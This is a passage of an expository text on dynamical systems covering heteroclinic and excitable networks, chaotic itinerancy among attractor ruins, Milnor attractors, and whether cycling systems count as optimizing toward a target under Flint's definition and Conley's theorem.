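For the satellite, a_AB, a_BC, a_BD, a_CA and a_DA are positive and the other seven are negative. These signs produce the connections for the same reason as in the May–Leonard equations. For example, in the invariant plane where only x_A and x_B are non-zero, A is a saddle, B is a sink and no equilibrium lies between them, so a robust connection leads from A to B.

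The graph must not contain an arrow from a state to itself or arrows in both directions between two states. If the satellite could also go from recording straight back to charging, A and B would each be unstable toward the other. In the plane of their two variables, a new equilibrium would then appear between them, with both variables positive, and would attract every path on which both are active.

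Their second method allows two-way transitions. It uses one variable to record the last state visited and another for each arrow, which is active only during that transition. It still excludes arrows from a state to itself, because a robust connection of the kind used here runs from a saddle to a sink within an invariant subspace, and a single equilibrium cannot be both in the same subspace.

These methods guarantee that the connections exist, but not that nearby paths approach the network. Ashwin and Postlethwaite conjecture that a larger network containing the intended one attracts nearby paths when every contraction rate exceeds every expansion rate and all the remaining directions are stable, and their simulations support this. Even when all the intended connections exist, paths may follow some of them rarely or never, as the one-way switching in the Kirk–Silber network shows.

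### Stable states with thresholds

In an excitable network, each state is stable against small pushes, but a push above some threshold sends the system to another state. A heteroclinic connection is the limiting case in which the threshold is zero. Ashwin and Postlethwaite's 2015 construction can produce either an excitable or a heteroclinic network from any graph without arrows from a state to itself.

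Their model has one cell for each state and one for each transition. The state cells inhibit one another, so one of them stays active and marks the current state. If a transition cell becomes active, it turns off the current state cell and turns on the next. Near a state, the activity of an outgoing transition cell grows at the rate

B − A − 1,

where A and B are now constants of the model. With A = 0.5 and B = 1.8, the rate is 0.3 and the state is a saddle. With B = 1.49 the rate is −0.01, so a small amount of activity dies away. The system moves on only if something raises the activity above about

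√(1 − √(B − A)) ≈ 0.07.

Changing one constant turns a heteroclinic network into an excitable one with the same directed connections between states. In a simulated cycle of three states without noise, the heteroclinic version visited all three in turn, staying longer each time, while the excitable version stopped at a stable state. With enough noise, both versions kept cycling.

Ashwin and Postlethwaite also simulated both versions of the Kirk–Silber network with noise. The path took either exit at random, so the noise removed the one-way restriction. The mean dwell time was about 10.3 time units in the heteroclinic version and 42.3 in the excitable one. These averages depend on the chosen constants, but there was also a real difference in spread, with visits much longer than the average more common in the excitable version. The competing explanations of the rat's taste responses involve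 the same contrast between attractors and saddles. In both versions, visits to the branching state seemed shorter than visits to the other states, since it has two exits.

### Cycles of cycles

A state in a network can represent a whole cycle. In the nine-species model of Voit and Meyer-Ortmanns, the three species in each group dominate in turn, and so do the groups. Each single-species saddle has two exits, one to the next species in the same group and one to a species in the next group.

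The growth rates alone make the groups change more slowly than the species, so the model needs no separate slow variable, but the rates have to lie within certain ranges. Near each saddle, the next species in the same group grows at rate 0.81 and the one in the next group at 0.72, so the path usually stays in the group at first. A given species of the next group grows during one visit in three and declines at only 0.17 during the other two, so it gains over each round and eventually takes over, much as species 4 did in the four-species example. Voit and Meyer-Ortmanns checked that the behaviour persists when the groups and species are not perfectly symmetrical.

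von der Gracht and Lohse (2026), in *Design of Hierarchical Excitable Networks*, give a general recipe. The designer supplies one graph for each group of states and a top-level graph that says which group may follow which. The three-step method above turns each graph into equations. A switching function then connects the levels. While the top-level variables are near state j, the equations for group j run normally, and otherwise the variables of that group decay toward zero.

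They prove that this realizes any such collection of graphs, provided that no graph has an arrow from a state to itself or arrows in both directions between two states, and that the regions in which the groups are active are small enough not to overlap. The connections within groups are heteroclinic. Those between groups are excitable with zero threshold, which means that some paths to the next group start arbitrarily close to the current one. They are not heteroclinic, because such a path does not approach the current group backward in time; the variables of the next group grow without limit.

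The proof establishes which connections exist, but not how long the path spends in each group. If the top level moves too fast, a group may switch off before it has made a single transition. To prevent this, von der Gracht and Lohse added constants that set the speed of each level. In one simulation, the top level was a cycle of three groups: two three-state cycles running in opposite directions and a Kirk–Silber network. The simulated path followed the design, but they have not proved that such networks attract nearby paths in general.

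The top level also receives no feedback from the groups, so it would switch from one group to the next on its own schedule, even if the current group had just begun a round.

### Separating the order from the states

Guo and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Programmable Sequential Memory in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, built a system whose order can change while it runs. Each memory is a pattern of phase differences in a network of oscillators, and it is stable as long as the connections between the oscillators have the right strengths. The system moves from one memory to the next as follows:

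1. The oscillators settle into the pattern that the current connection strengths make stable.
2. A slower set of variables tracks which memory this is. Its lag helps to set the dwell time.
3. Once the oscillators have settled, a still slower set of variables shifts toward the next memory. A routing matrix K specifies which one that is.
4. This shift changes the connection strengths. The old pattern is no longer stable, and the oscillators move to the new one.

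The last step works only if the old pattern lies in the basin of the new one. Guo and Pasqualetti give conditions for this and a formula for the connection strengths in a chain of rings where neighbouring rings share one oscillator.

One can change the order of visits by changing K, without altering the stored patterns. An outside signal can also select among several matrices, or blend them, without restarting the network. Changing K is therefore close to what Flint calls retargeting, if an order of visits can be a target at all. Guo and Pasqualetti used simulations to test both their prediction of the dwell time and the switching between orders.

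They contrast their system with earlier ones, including heteroclinic cycles, in which they say changing the order requires changing the weights that store the memories. This is true of networks that store the memories and their order in the same weights, but not of the three-step method above. Its states stay at the same points whatever the values of a_ij, so a designer can reverse an arrow without moving any state. Each of those states has only one active variable, whereas Guo and Pasqualetti achieved the same separation of order from memory for memories that are patterns across a whole network.

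## Chaotic itinerancy: wandering among attractor ruins

In a heteroclinic network, one can list in advance which state may follow which. Chaotic itinerancy is less orderly. The system's path settles into a regular motion for a while, breaks out into chaos, then settles into the same regular motion or a different one. No outside push is needed, because one deterministic rule can produce both the settling and the escape. Researchers call the regions where the path settles attractor ruins, since they draw paths in as an attractor would but cannot hold them.

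### Three discoveries and a list of features

Three researchers found this behaviour independently in the late 1980s. Tsuda (2013) recounts in *Chaotic itinerancy* that Kensuke Ikeda saw it in a model of an optical system with delayed feedback, where the light kept switching among several modes. Ichiro Tsuda saw it in a neural network that recalled one stored memory after another, and Kunihiko Kaneko saw it in a large set of identical chaotic elements, each influencing all the others. They decided these were cases of one phenomenon and named it chaotic itinerancy.

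Kaneko and Tsuda (2003), in *Chaotic Itinerancy*, describe three characteristics:

- The system has several ordered, low-dimensional motions. Each attracts paths from a wide region but is unstable in at least one direction.
- Paths leave an ordered motion by restricted routes, so where the system goes next can depend on where it has been.
- Attraction and escape roughly balance. If attraction were stronger, the path would settle for good, and if escape were stronger, it would remain chaotic.

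The balance shows up in the Lyapunov exponents, the long-run average rates at which nearby paths separate or converge in each direction. In the systems Kaneko and Tsuda examined, many of these exponents were close to zero.

This is a list of symptoms, and no agreed theorem establishes which systems must have them. Jaworek and Pilarczyk (2026), in *Set-Oriented Approach to the Analysis of Chaotic Itinerancy*, write that chaotic itinerancy still has no strict definition or rigorous criterion. Two researchers can therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is chaotically itinerant.

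### Kaneko's coupled maps

Kaneko's model has N elements, each described by a single number, and time advances in steps. If x_i(n) is the value of element i at step n, the rule is

x_i(n+1) = (1 − ε)f(x_i(n)) + (ε/N)Σ_j f(x_j(n)), with f(x) = 1 − ax².

An element on its own would follow x → f(x), which is chaotic for many values of a up to 2. This chaos drives the elements apart, while the second term, the coupling, pulls each one toward the average with strength ε.

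To see which effect is stronger, we can compare two elements with nearly equal values. Both receive the same average, so it cancels out of their difference, and each step multiplies that difference by about 2a(1 − ε)|x|. With a = 2 and ε = 0.2574, this factor is 2.97|x|, so the difference shrinks when |x| is less than about 0.34 and grows otherwise. The two elements synchronize if the shrinking outweighs the growth over many steps.

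As with identical neurons, every way of grouping the elements defines an invariant subspace. Kaneko calls each synchronized group a cluster. Ten elements in clusters of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 move in five dimensions instead of ten, because one number describes each cluster. There are 12,600 ways to divide ten elements into clusters of these sizes, and the dynamics are the same for each because the elements are identical.

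*Prevalence of Milnor Attractors and Chaotic Itinerancy in 'High'-dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Kaneko, 2003) describes four regimes that the model passes through as *a* increases, distinguished by how the elements cluster. In the first, all the elements can synchronize. In the second, the attractors have a few clusters. In the third, many different groupings coexist, and chaotic itinerancy often occurs. In the fourth, there is no synchrony.

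Suppose the path is near a state with two clusters, so that it moves in roughly two dimensions. Kaneko and Tsuda describe how it often leaves:

1. The two clusters approach each other until all the elements move almost as one. The effective number of dimensions falls from two to about one.
2. Every element now approximately follows x → f(x), which is more unstable than the motion with two clusters. With the constants above, small gaps grow by an average of about 49 per cent per step, so a gap of one millionth becomes large in about 35 steps.
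3. The clusters break up. The elements move more or less independently, and the effective number of dimensions rises sharply.
4. The path wanders until it enters a region from which one of the groupings attracts it, and the number of dimensions falls again.

*Analysis of the Chaotic Itinerancy Phenomenon using Entropy and Clustering* (2025) follows a path of a system with three elements, using the constants above. Over 20,000 steps, the path visited three ruins, jumping among four small regions in a fixed order in each. The average visit lasted between 54 and 74 steps, depending on the ruin, but half of all visits lasted no more than about ten. The chaotic stretches averaged 27 steps. When Mierski and Pilarczyk raised ε from 0.2574 to 0.2576, the wandering stopped and the path settled on a stable periodic orbit.

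### Ruins as Milnor attractors

An attractor ruin has to attract a large set of starting states and still let paths go. Milnor's definition of an attractor allows for this, because it requires a basin of positive volume but no stability. Tsuda and Umemura (2003), in *Chaotic itinerancy generated by coupling of Milnor attractors*, use a one-dimensional example that shows how it can happen. A state x moves round a circle of circumference 1 by the rule

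x → x + ω(1 − cos 2πx).

With ω = 0.14, the point 0 is fixed and every other state moves forward. A state just behind 0 approaches it without passing it. A state just ahead of 0 moves away, travels round the circle and approaches 0 from behind. Every path therefore converges to 0, but even the smallest push forward from 0 sends the state all the way round. The state leaves slowly, because at a small distance x from 0 each step is only about 2.8x². After a push of 0.001, it takes about 360 steps to get clear of 0.

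In a system with several attractors, a small disturbance can move the path from one attractor to another. Kaneko measured this by randomly disturbing states on an attractor and recording how often the path returned. He defined the attractor's strength as the largest disturbance from which the path always returned. An attractor of strength zero has a basin of positive volume, but some arbitrarily small disturbances move the path off it permanently. Kaneko reserves the name "Milnor attractor" for this case, although Milnor's definition also covers stable attractors.

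He tested four attractors of a system with ten elements and a = 1.64. Two were robust, with strengths of about 0.01 and 0.0012. The other two had a strength of zero, meaning that the slightest disturbance could push the system out of them, yet they attracted 42 and 29 per cent of all starting states, or 71 per cent together.

Kaneko suggests that chaotic itinerancy is movement through a network of such attractors. A path takes infinitely long to converge exactly to an attractor, so some disturbance will dislodge it before it arrives, and it will then move toward another. The connections have a direction, since a path may be able to go from one attractor to another but not back.

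This account has a gap, because an undisturbed path in the basin of a Milnor attractor would never leave it. Kaneko acknowledges that the ordered states may be former Milnor attractors that have become weakly unstable. In that case the path can leave them without a disturbance, but they are no longer attractors even in Milnor's sense.

Simulations cannot easily settle the matter. Once two elements agree in every digit the computer stores, the program gives them identical values from then on, even if their synchrony is unstable. The simulated path may then stay in a ruin that the exact path would leave, much as rounding can stop a simulated heteroclinic cycle at a saddle.

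### Why five to ten elements may be enough

Kaneko found Milnor attractors over a broad range of values of the constants. This surprised him because an attractor usually has strength zero only when it touches the boundary of its own basin, which in a simple system happens only at special values. He averaged the share of starting states that led to Milnor attractors over values of a from 1.55 to 1.72. The average share rose as N increased from about 5 to 10 and then levelled off.

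His first explanation was that the attractors become crowded, since the number of ways to arrange N elements grows roughly as (N − 1)! while the volume of the state space grows only exponentially, say as 2^N. He rejected this because the Milnor attractors were most dominant after many of the other attractors had already disappeared. The ten-element example also counts against crowding, since its two robust groupings come in 12,600 and 6,300 equivalent versions and its two fragile ones in only 120 and 630.

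His revised argument counts the boundaries between basins instead. Suppose each element has a threshold that separates two outcomes. Without coupling, the N thresholds cut the state space into 2^N boxes, and the distance from an attractor to the nearest boundary doesn't depend on N. With coupling, each boundary depends on the states of all the elements. Exchanging identical elements can turn one such boundary into up to about (N − 1)! others. If these outnumber the boxes, boundaries should pass much closer to the attractors and touch them more often.

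| N | 2^N | (N − 1)! |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 120 |
| 7 | 128 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 362,880 |

The crossover comes at N = 6. Kaneko calls the explanation rough, and the crossover depends on the choice of two outcomes per element. With three outcomes it would be at N = 9, and with four at N = 12. The simulations are better evidence for the range of 5 to 10 than this argument is. Kaneko also found a similar increase when the elements were not identical, although the share of Milnor attractors seemed smaller.

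The estimate concerns how common Milnor attractors are and does not set a minimum size for chaotic itinerancy. Mierski and Pilarczyk report chaotic itinerancy in a system with only three elements.

### Five maps in a ring

Tsuda and Umemura built a system from parts that each have Milnor attractors. They placed five copies of the circle rule in a ring, with ω = 0.5, and coupled each copy to its two neighbours with strength ε. At this value of ω, each copy has two one-sided fixed points, at 0 and ½.

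The ruins are the remains of attracting closed curves, not these fixed points. When ε = 0.08885, the coupled system has five such curves, which differ only in how the elements are labelled. A path on one of them returns to it after any push smaller than about 0.00002. This threshold falls to zero as ε increases. At ε = 0.088858, an increase of about 0.01 per cent, a path follows one of the curves for a time, escapes into chaos and later returns to the same curve or another.

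Visit lengths followed two exponential distributions, with means of about 38 and 350 steps. Paths could leave most parts of a curve quickly but took much longer to leave near a section where two of the elements were almost synchronized. The chaotic excursions between visits lasted about 160 steps on average. After an excursion of fewer than about 120 steps, the next curve depended on the previous one. After a longer excursion, all five curves were about equally likely, regardless of which one the path had visited last.

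Tsuda and Umemura found only temporary wandering in a ring of ten elements, although ten is well within the range where Kaneko found Milnor attractors to be common. The likely reason is that every element influences every other in Kaneko's model, while a ring of five has half of the possible connections and a ring of ten has fewer than a quarter.

### Other mechanisms

Namikawa, in *Chaotic itinerancy and power-law residence time distribution in stochastic dynamical system*, argues that genuine Milnor attractors would end the wandering. In his simplified model, the distance from the current ruin is e^(−k). At each step, k rises by 1 with probability p or falls by 1 with probability 1 − p. When k can fall no further, the path leaves, and fixed probabilities determine its next ruin.

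If p is ½, the probability of a visit of length t falls off as t^(−3/2), so very long visits are fairly common. If p is smaller, long visits are much rarer. If p is greater than ½, the path may move closer to the ruin forever, which makes that ruin a Milnor attractor. With p = 0.6 at every ruin, each visit has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so 11 per cent of paths are still wandering after ten visits.

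Namikawa concludes that the wandering in Tsuda and Umemura's system is either temporary or has transitions that no fixed table of probabilities between ruins can describe. The dependence on the previous curve doesn't show which is true, because such a table allows for it. His objection fails if the collapsed curves are merely unstable and don't permanently hold a positive share of paths.

Namikawa proposes that the path leaves an invariant subspace because the subspace has become unstable in the directions that lead out of it. In his simulations of Kaneko's model with ten elements, visit lengths followed a power law, as this mechanism predicts. Tsuda and Umemura found an exponential distribution instead, so chaotic itinerancy cannot be defined by the distribution of visit lengths.

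Kaneko and Tsuda discuss several other routes to chaotic itinerancy. One starts from a heteroclinic cycle and "thickens" it by replacing some of the resting states or connections with chaotic motion. Another uses elements with very different speeds, where changes in the fast elements successively alter the slow ones. If the ordered states are fixed points, the system can't leave them without noise, as in Tsuda's original neural network.

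Similar wandering occurs in frictionless systems, such as a set of coupled pendulums. These systems preserve volume and therefore have no attractors, so the account based on Milnor attractors cannot apply to them directly. Kaneko conceded this in *On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System*, where he described that account as an ideal limit.

### Comparison with a heteroclinic cycle

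| | Heteroclinic cycle | Chaotic itinerancy |
|---|---|---|
| What the path visits | Saddles, usually resting states | Attractor ruins, which may be periodic or chaotic motions |
| Order of visits | Fixed if each saddle has one exit | Usually irregular, though some transitions may be more likely |
| Dwell times | Lengthen by a steady factor without noise | Vary widely, with no steady lengthening |
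| Role of noise | Stops the lengthening and sets the average dwell time | Unnecessary in many models, but essential if the ruins are fixed points |
| Predictability | The next state is known, but errors in timing grow | The next ruin is usually known only as a probability |

Kaneko and Tsuda rank systems by how strongly one ordered state influences the next, which depends on how narrow the routes between the states are. The routes are narrowest in a heteroclinic cycle, where each is a single curve. In chains of elements that influence only their neighbours, the system may switch among a few wave patterns in a limited number of ways. An atmospheric model by Itoh and Kimoto also has preferred routes among its long-lasting weather patterns, which match those of the real atmosphere well. In Kaneko's fully connected model, by contrast, a long chaotic stretch leaves almost no trace of the previous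 grouping.

Chaotic itinerancy is the harder of the two to predict, because a small error in the measured state can grow enough during a chaotic stretch to change which ruin the system visits next.

### Detection, and confusion with noise

For years, most researchers identified chaotic itinerancy from plots of simulated paths. Tsuda and Umemura proposed slow convergence of the Lyapunov exponents as a numerical sign. They averaged the largest exponent over blocks of 100,000 steps. In ordinary chaos, the variance of the estimate fell to around 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. In the itinerant system it stayed at around 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, because the path spends long and unequal periods in ordered and chaotic regions.

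Mierski and Pilarczyk automated the search for chaotic itinerancy. They measured how disordered the path was within a sliding window of 201 steps. This disorder rises and falls in an itinerant system, but stays high in ordinary chaos and low in regular motion. They then used a clustering program to find the regions where the path spent most of its time, and tested whether the order and lengths of the visits were random, but detected no pattern. Over a wide range of constants, their method picked out roughly the region that Kaneko had marked by eye in 1990.

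Jaworek and Pilarczyk analyzed the whole state space instead of a single path. They divided it into small cells, estimated the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and discarded the weak connections to see whether separate regions remained. Two coupled logistic maps failed this test, but three circle maps of the Tsuda-Umemura type passed, with three regions of similar size in which the motion was more orderly than average.

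However, between 32 and 44 per cent of the probability in each region left at every step, so the average stay was only two or three steps. The coarse cells probably exaggerate this leakage, but these figures are weak evidence of long visits. The method also becomes impractical with more maps. Three maps required 216,000 cells, and Tsuda and Umemura's original five would require about 778 million at the same resolution.

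None of these methods reliably distinguishes chaotic itinerancy from noise that drives a system between ordinary attractors. Noise-driven switching also produces regular periods separated by irregular transitions, and the order and timing of those transitions can pass a test for randomness. In a simulation, researchers know whether the equations contain noise, but with a recording, this is usually part of what they are trying to find out.

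Changing the noise would be a better test. In the standard theory, a system escapes an attractor by crossing an energy barrier ΔE, at a rate proportional to e^(−ΔE/kT), where kT measures the strength of the thermal noise. If the barrier is ten times kT, halving the temperature makes the average stay about 22,000 times longer. A deterministically itinerant system would keep wandering even without noise. The test is less clear for systems like Tsuda's network, which has no barrier to cross but still needs a small push.

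Visit lengths are a second clue, as with the rat's taste responses. Their standard deviation should be about equal to their mean if noise drives the escape, and smaller near a saddle. In Mierski and Pilarczyk's three-element system, it was about 1.7 to 3.1 times the mean. This fits a ruin that some paths leave almost at once and others follow for a long time. But an attractor with several internal states, or mistakes in deciding when a visit begins, could produce the same spread. Before Mierski and Pilarczyk corrected isolated points their program had misclassified, the median visit lasted one step.

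The most convincing experiments come from physical systems with adjustable coupling. Kiss and Hudson built an array of electrochemical oscillators and changed the coupling between them, which moved the array from full synchrony through clusters to independent motion. They also observed itinerancy, with changes in the effective number of dimensions that Kaneko and Tsuda consider remarkably similar to those in coupled maps.

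### Tsuda's account of memory and thought

In a Hopfield network, a stimulus leads the network to one stored memory, where it stays. Tsuda wanted to explain how one memory leads to another without a preset order. In his network, the memories are weakly unstable, so the activity stays near one for a while and then moves on. *Chaotic itinerancy and its roles in cognitive neurodynamics* (Tsuda, 2015) extends the idea to cognition in general. The ordered states stand for perceptions, thoughts and memories, the chaotic motion between them is a search, and the whole trajectory corresponds to a sequence in thinking, speaking or writing.

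Much of the evidence comes from Walter Freeman's work on the olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell in mammals. Tsuda reports that when an animal smells an odour it has learned, the bulb's electrical activity converges to a rhythm specific to that odour. A new odour makes the activity wander chaotically among the learned patterns, which Freeman called the "I don't know" state. Leslie Kay found that activity in the rat's olfactory system and hippocampus changes state as the animal anticipates an odour, perceives it, decides what to do and acts.

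In one experiment, a network in cultured hippocampal tissue moved irregularly among five kinds of activity under a high concentration of carbachol, a drug that activates certain receptors. Atropine, which blocks the same receptors, stopped the transitions and tended to leave the network in one of the five, depending on where it started. This could happen if the drugs turned attractors into ruins and back. It could also happen if carbachol strengthened the noise or lowered the barriers between five ordinary attractors.

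Freeman interpreted his recordings differently. He proposed that the activity converges to a true attractor, and then the entire set of attractors collapses and a new set forms. Tsuda accepts that a sudden collapse would leave no ruins, but replies that a gradual one would if the attractors changed more slowly than the activity converged. To choose between these accounts, an experimenter would have to measure how quickly the attractors change, which is much harder than recording the activity.

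Tsuda (2001), in *Toward an interpretation of dynamic neural activity*, also endorses Skarda and Freeman's stronger hypothesis that animals can neither record nor perceive odours without chaos, and says his own model's behaviour strongly suggests it. A model can show that chaos is enough for a certain kind of recall, but not that animals need it. A further complication is that Freeman's detailed model of the olfactory system, as Tsuda notes, needs added noise to keep its irregular activity stable.

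Kaneko's most speculative proposal is about short-term memory, which a classic psychological estimate puts at about seven items, plus or minus two. He notes that Milnor attractors become common at about the same number of dimensions. If remembering k items in order requires an attractor in k dimensions, longer lists might correspond to fragile attractors that any small disturbance would erase. He limits the argument to highly connected networks and says a hierarchical arrangement could hold more. His ten-element example has robust attractors as well as fragile ones, so having more dimensions does not by itself rule out a stable memory.

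## Does the set of visited states count as a target?

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves robustly from a broad basin toward a small set of states. Nearly every path of the May–Leonard model approaches such a set, the loop made of three saddles and their connecting orbits, and approaches it again after a push. By this definition, the model optimizes toward the loop, even though it never comes to rest.

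The first premise is a definition, so it may be a poor account of optimization but not a false one. The second is a claim about particular systems. The part about size holds easily, because a loop is a curve and has no volume in a three-dimensional state space.

The target here is the whole loop, because the path converges to the loop but not to the three saddles alone. It spends an ever larger share of its time near the saddles, but it always leaves each one and crosses to the next. When α and β are both above 1, however, all three single-species states are stable, as Jaramillo and colleagues recount. The path then ends at one of them, so the target is a set of three points.

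### Six cases

When α + β is greater than 2, the basin of the May–Leonard cycle contains almost every state with all three species present, so the cycle passes Flint's test. The exception is a push that wipes out a species, which ends the cycling.

The words "despite perturbations" matter to the definition when the pushes never stop or when the edge of the basin touches the target itself, and both happen in the cases below. Critics of the definition have argued that the words are redundant, because a push that leaves the state inside the basin cannot stop it from approaching the target. That is true of a single push to a state well inside the basin.

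Additive noise constantly pushes the path off the loop, so the path stays in a thin tube around the loop and never converges to it. In the running example (α = 1.3, β = 0.8) with noise of strength 10⁻⁶, species 2 grows from about a millionth at rate 0.2 during a visit to A, while species 3 declines from nearly 1 at rate 0.3. The two are equally common after about 28 time units, at a level of 0.00025, which is roughly the furthest the path gets from the loop.

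Normally distributed noise will eventually push the path out of any tube, but the path then comes back. Flint's definition requires only a tendency, so the tube still meets it. In a closed population, however, random births and deaths end the cycling with a single surviving species, so the target is that final state.

**The limit cycle left by mutation** is the clearest pass of the six. Nearby trajectories converge to it, and mutation brings back a species that a perturbation has removed. It is therefore more robust, by Flint's own measure, than the heteroclinic cycle it replaces. It also survives small changes to the equations that would destroy the heteroclinic cycle.

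**Neutral orbits.** When α + β is exactly 2, the total population s obeys

ds/dt = s(1 − s),

so it tends to 1 from any positive value. A push that doubles the total has almost worn off after five time units, when s is within 0.4 per cent of 1 again. The path then stays on one of the closed loops that fill the plane s = 1.

The starting proportions determine which loop the path follows, because x₁x₂x₃/s³ stays constant along a path. A push that multiplies all three populations by the same factor doesn't change this quantity, so the path returns to its old loop. Almost any other push moves the path to a different loop. So the triangle of states with s = 1 is a target in Flint's sense, but the individual loops within it are not.

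In the four-saddle example with exits from B to C and D, the path went round A–B–C at first and then stayed on A–B–D. Only the cycle A–B–D counts as a target here, because the path visited C but did not approach it in the end. The states a system visits can therefore differ from those it tends toward. With noise, the path keeps taking both exits, and the target becomes a tube around the whole network.

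*Heteroclinic networks in coupled cell systems* (2026) warns that a network can also fail to be a target at all if too many of the paths that leave its equilibria also leave the network.

In chaotic itinerancy, a single attractor ruin does not count as a target, because paths escape from it. The whole region the path wanders through may count, if the wandering is permanent and the region is small compared with its basin. No general result guarantees either condition. If the wandering is temporary, the target is whatever the path settles on.

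Kaneko's fragile attractors show why the definition needs its clause about perturbations, since they have broad basins and no robustness.

The nearest case in Flint's essay is a table of moving billiard balls, which he rules out because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A small push to an itinerant system can also change which attractor ruin comes next. Flint's verdict on the billiard table holds if a state consists only of the balls' positions, because the balls can stop almost anywhere and there is no small target. But if a state also includes velocities, friction takes the table from almost any state to one in which every velocity is zero. For ten balls on a flat table, this fixes 20 of the 40 numbers that describe the state. The set of resting states is then a target, much as the triangle is for the neutral orbits.

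| Case | What paths approach | Effect of a push | Target in Flint's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–Leonard cycle | The loop of saddles and connecting orbits | Cycling resumes unless a species has died out | The loop |
| The same with additive noise | A thin tube around the loop | Cycling resumes | The tube, as a tendency |
| Limit cycle left by mutation | One closed path | Cycling resumes even after the loss of a species | The closed path |
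| Neutral orbits, α + β = 2 | The triangle where the populations add up to 1 | The path usually moves to another loop in the triangle | The triangle, but no single loop |
| Branching network without noise | In the example, one of its two cycles | The path may take the other exit for a while | The cycle that keeps the path, not the whole network |
| Chaotic itinerancy | The whole wandering region, if the wandering lasts | The next ruin may change | The region, if it is small, but no single ruin |

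### Nothing gets better

Optimization seems to involve some quantity that improves. A ball in a valley loses energy until it stops, and the program that computes the square root of two reduces its error at each step. But if a system goes from A to B to C and back to A, it is hard to see what could have improved.

The energy argument that ruled out repeating sequences under symmetric inhibition also rules out heteroclinic cycles in any system where some continuous function V falls along every path that is not at rest. This includes any system with dx/dt = −∇V, where V changes at the rate −|∇V|². Suppose such a system had a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. On the connecting orbit from A to B, V starts close to V(A), ends close to V(B) and only falls in between, so V(A) > V(B). The other two connections give V(B) > V(C) and V(C) > V(A), so V(A) would have to be greater than itself, which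 is impossible.

Bortolan, Kalita and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing cycles in Lotka-Volterra systems*, use an argument of this kind to find ecological models without cycles. Their function is a weighted sum of invasion rates, where the invasion rate of an absent species is the rate at which it would grow from a tiny population. They prove that the sum falls along every connection if, with suitable weights on the species, each species affects its own growth more strongly than all the others do together. In the May–Leonard equations, this condition is α + β < 1.

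For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and equal weights, the sum is 3 when no species is present, 1.2 with one, about 0.46 with two and 0 with all three. Each successful invasion leaves less room for further ones, so the process has to end. In the running example, the sum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 at A, B and C alike, so the function gives the cycle no direction.

Bortolan and colleagues also treat a case suggesting that a system can have a target without having a downhill function. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, a heteroclinic cycle exists, so no continuous function can fall along every path. But the cycle lies in the faces where a species is missing, and it does not attract. Every path with all three species present settles at the coexistence point, where each population is 0.4, and that point is a clear target.

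### A function that falls on the way to the cycle

A better reply is to ask for less. The function need not fall around the cycle, only on the way to it. Tang, Yuan and Ma (2012), in *Determine dynamical behaviors by the Lyapunov function in competitive Lotka-Volterra systems*, constructed one for the May–Leonard model. Let s again be the total population, let Q = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁, and define

W = x₁x₂x₃/s³.

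W is 1/27 when the three populations are equal and 0 when any species is missing. Its rate of change takes three steps:

1. The logarithm of x₁x₂x₃ changes at the sum of the three species' growth rates, which is 3 − (1 + α + β)s.
2. Adding the three equations and dividing by s shows that ln s changes at the rate 1 − s − (α + β − 2)Q/s.
3. Subtracting three times the second rate from the first gives

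d(ln W)/dt = (α + β − 2)(3Q − s²)/s.

The quantity s² − 3Q equals half of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)², so it is positive unless all three populations are equal. If α + β is greater than 2, W therefore falls whenever all three species are present and their populations are not all equal. If α + β is less than 2, W rises and the populations become equal. If α + β is exactly 2, W stays constant, which is why the starting proportions determine the loop.

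Near A, s is almost 1 and Q is almost 0, so ln W falls at a rate of 0.1 in the running example. Species 2 grows there at 0.2 and species 3 declines at 0.3, so their product shrinks at the same rate of 0.1. Halfway between two saddles, where two species are at a half each, the rate is only 0.025, but it never reaches zero. By the end of the ninth visit, about 750 time units after the start, W has shrunk by a factor of roughly 10³².

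W is 0 everywhere on the cycle, so it measures progress toward the cycle but not around it. W alone does not locate the cycle, because it is also 0 at every other state with a missing species. Tang and colleagues add an argument that the total population tends to 1, but this is only approximately true. In the running example, competition holds the total about 2 per cent below 1 on the crossings between saddles, even on the cycle itself.

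### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley proved that a function of this type exists far more generally. Norton (1995) explains the result in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* and argues that it deserves that title. Conley wanted concepts that would still apply when a model is only roughly right, and one of his examples was the fluctuation of animal populations.

The main concept is a path that follows a rule with small errors. The rule moves the state in steps, and after each step the state may jump by less than some distance ε. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, such a path leads from it back to itself. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same piece if, for every ε > 0, such paths lead from each to the other. In continuous time, the jumps have to be separated by some minimum interval, since otherwise they could add up to any motion.

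Norton gives two examples on a circle, each with a resting point at the top and another at the bottom. In one, every other state moves round in the same direction. A state approaching the top never passes it without a tiny jump. After that jump it moves toward the bottom, where another tiny jump takes it past that point too, so every state on this circle is chain recurrent. In the other, the states on both sides move up toward the top. A small jump from the top leads only back to the top, so just the two resting points are chain recurrent. The first circle is a miniature heteroclinic cycle and the second is a miniature valley, although both have the same two resting points.

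Conley's theorem applies to any continuous rule on a compact space, which in the present setting means one that is bounded and includes its own edges. It guarantees a continuous function that falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set, is constant on each piece of that set, and takes a different value on each piece. The May–Leonard cycle lies within a single piece, because an arbitrarily small jump at A is enough to introduce species 2, and likewise at B and C. The function must then have one value at all three saddles and on the connections between them. (W comes close to being such a function, but it stays at 1/27 while three equal populations grow toward the coexistence point.)

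Treating the set of visited states as the target is a good answer to the objection that nothing improves as the system moves among them. The system gets closer to its target only until it reaches the set, just as a ball rolling into a valley gets closer only until it reaches the bottom. The only difference is that the system keeps moving afterwards.

But the theorem does not always identify the target in the table. Near a branching network, small jumps can send the path through either exit, so both cycles belong to one piece and Conley's function has the same value on each. The function therefore does not change when the path makes its one-way switch from A–B–C to A–B–D. The theorem's pieces describe where a path could go with arbitrarily small errors, which fits the noisy version of the network better than the exact one.

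### The same problem in games

Game theorists met this difficulty when studying how players learn. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that in some games, players who always respond to their opponents' past choices never settle into a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would want to change strategy alone.

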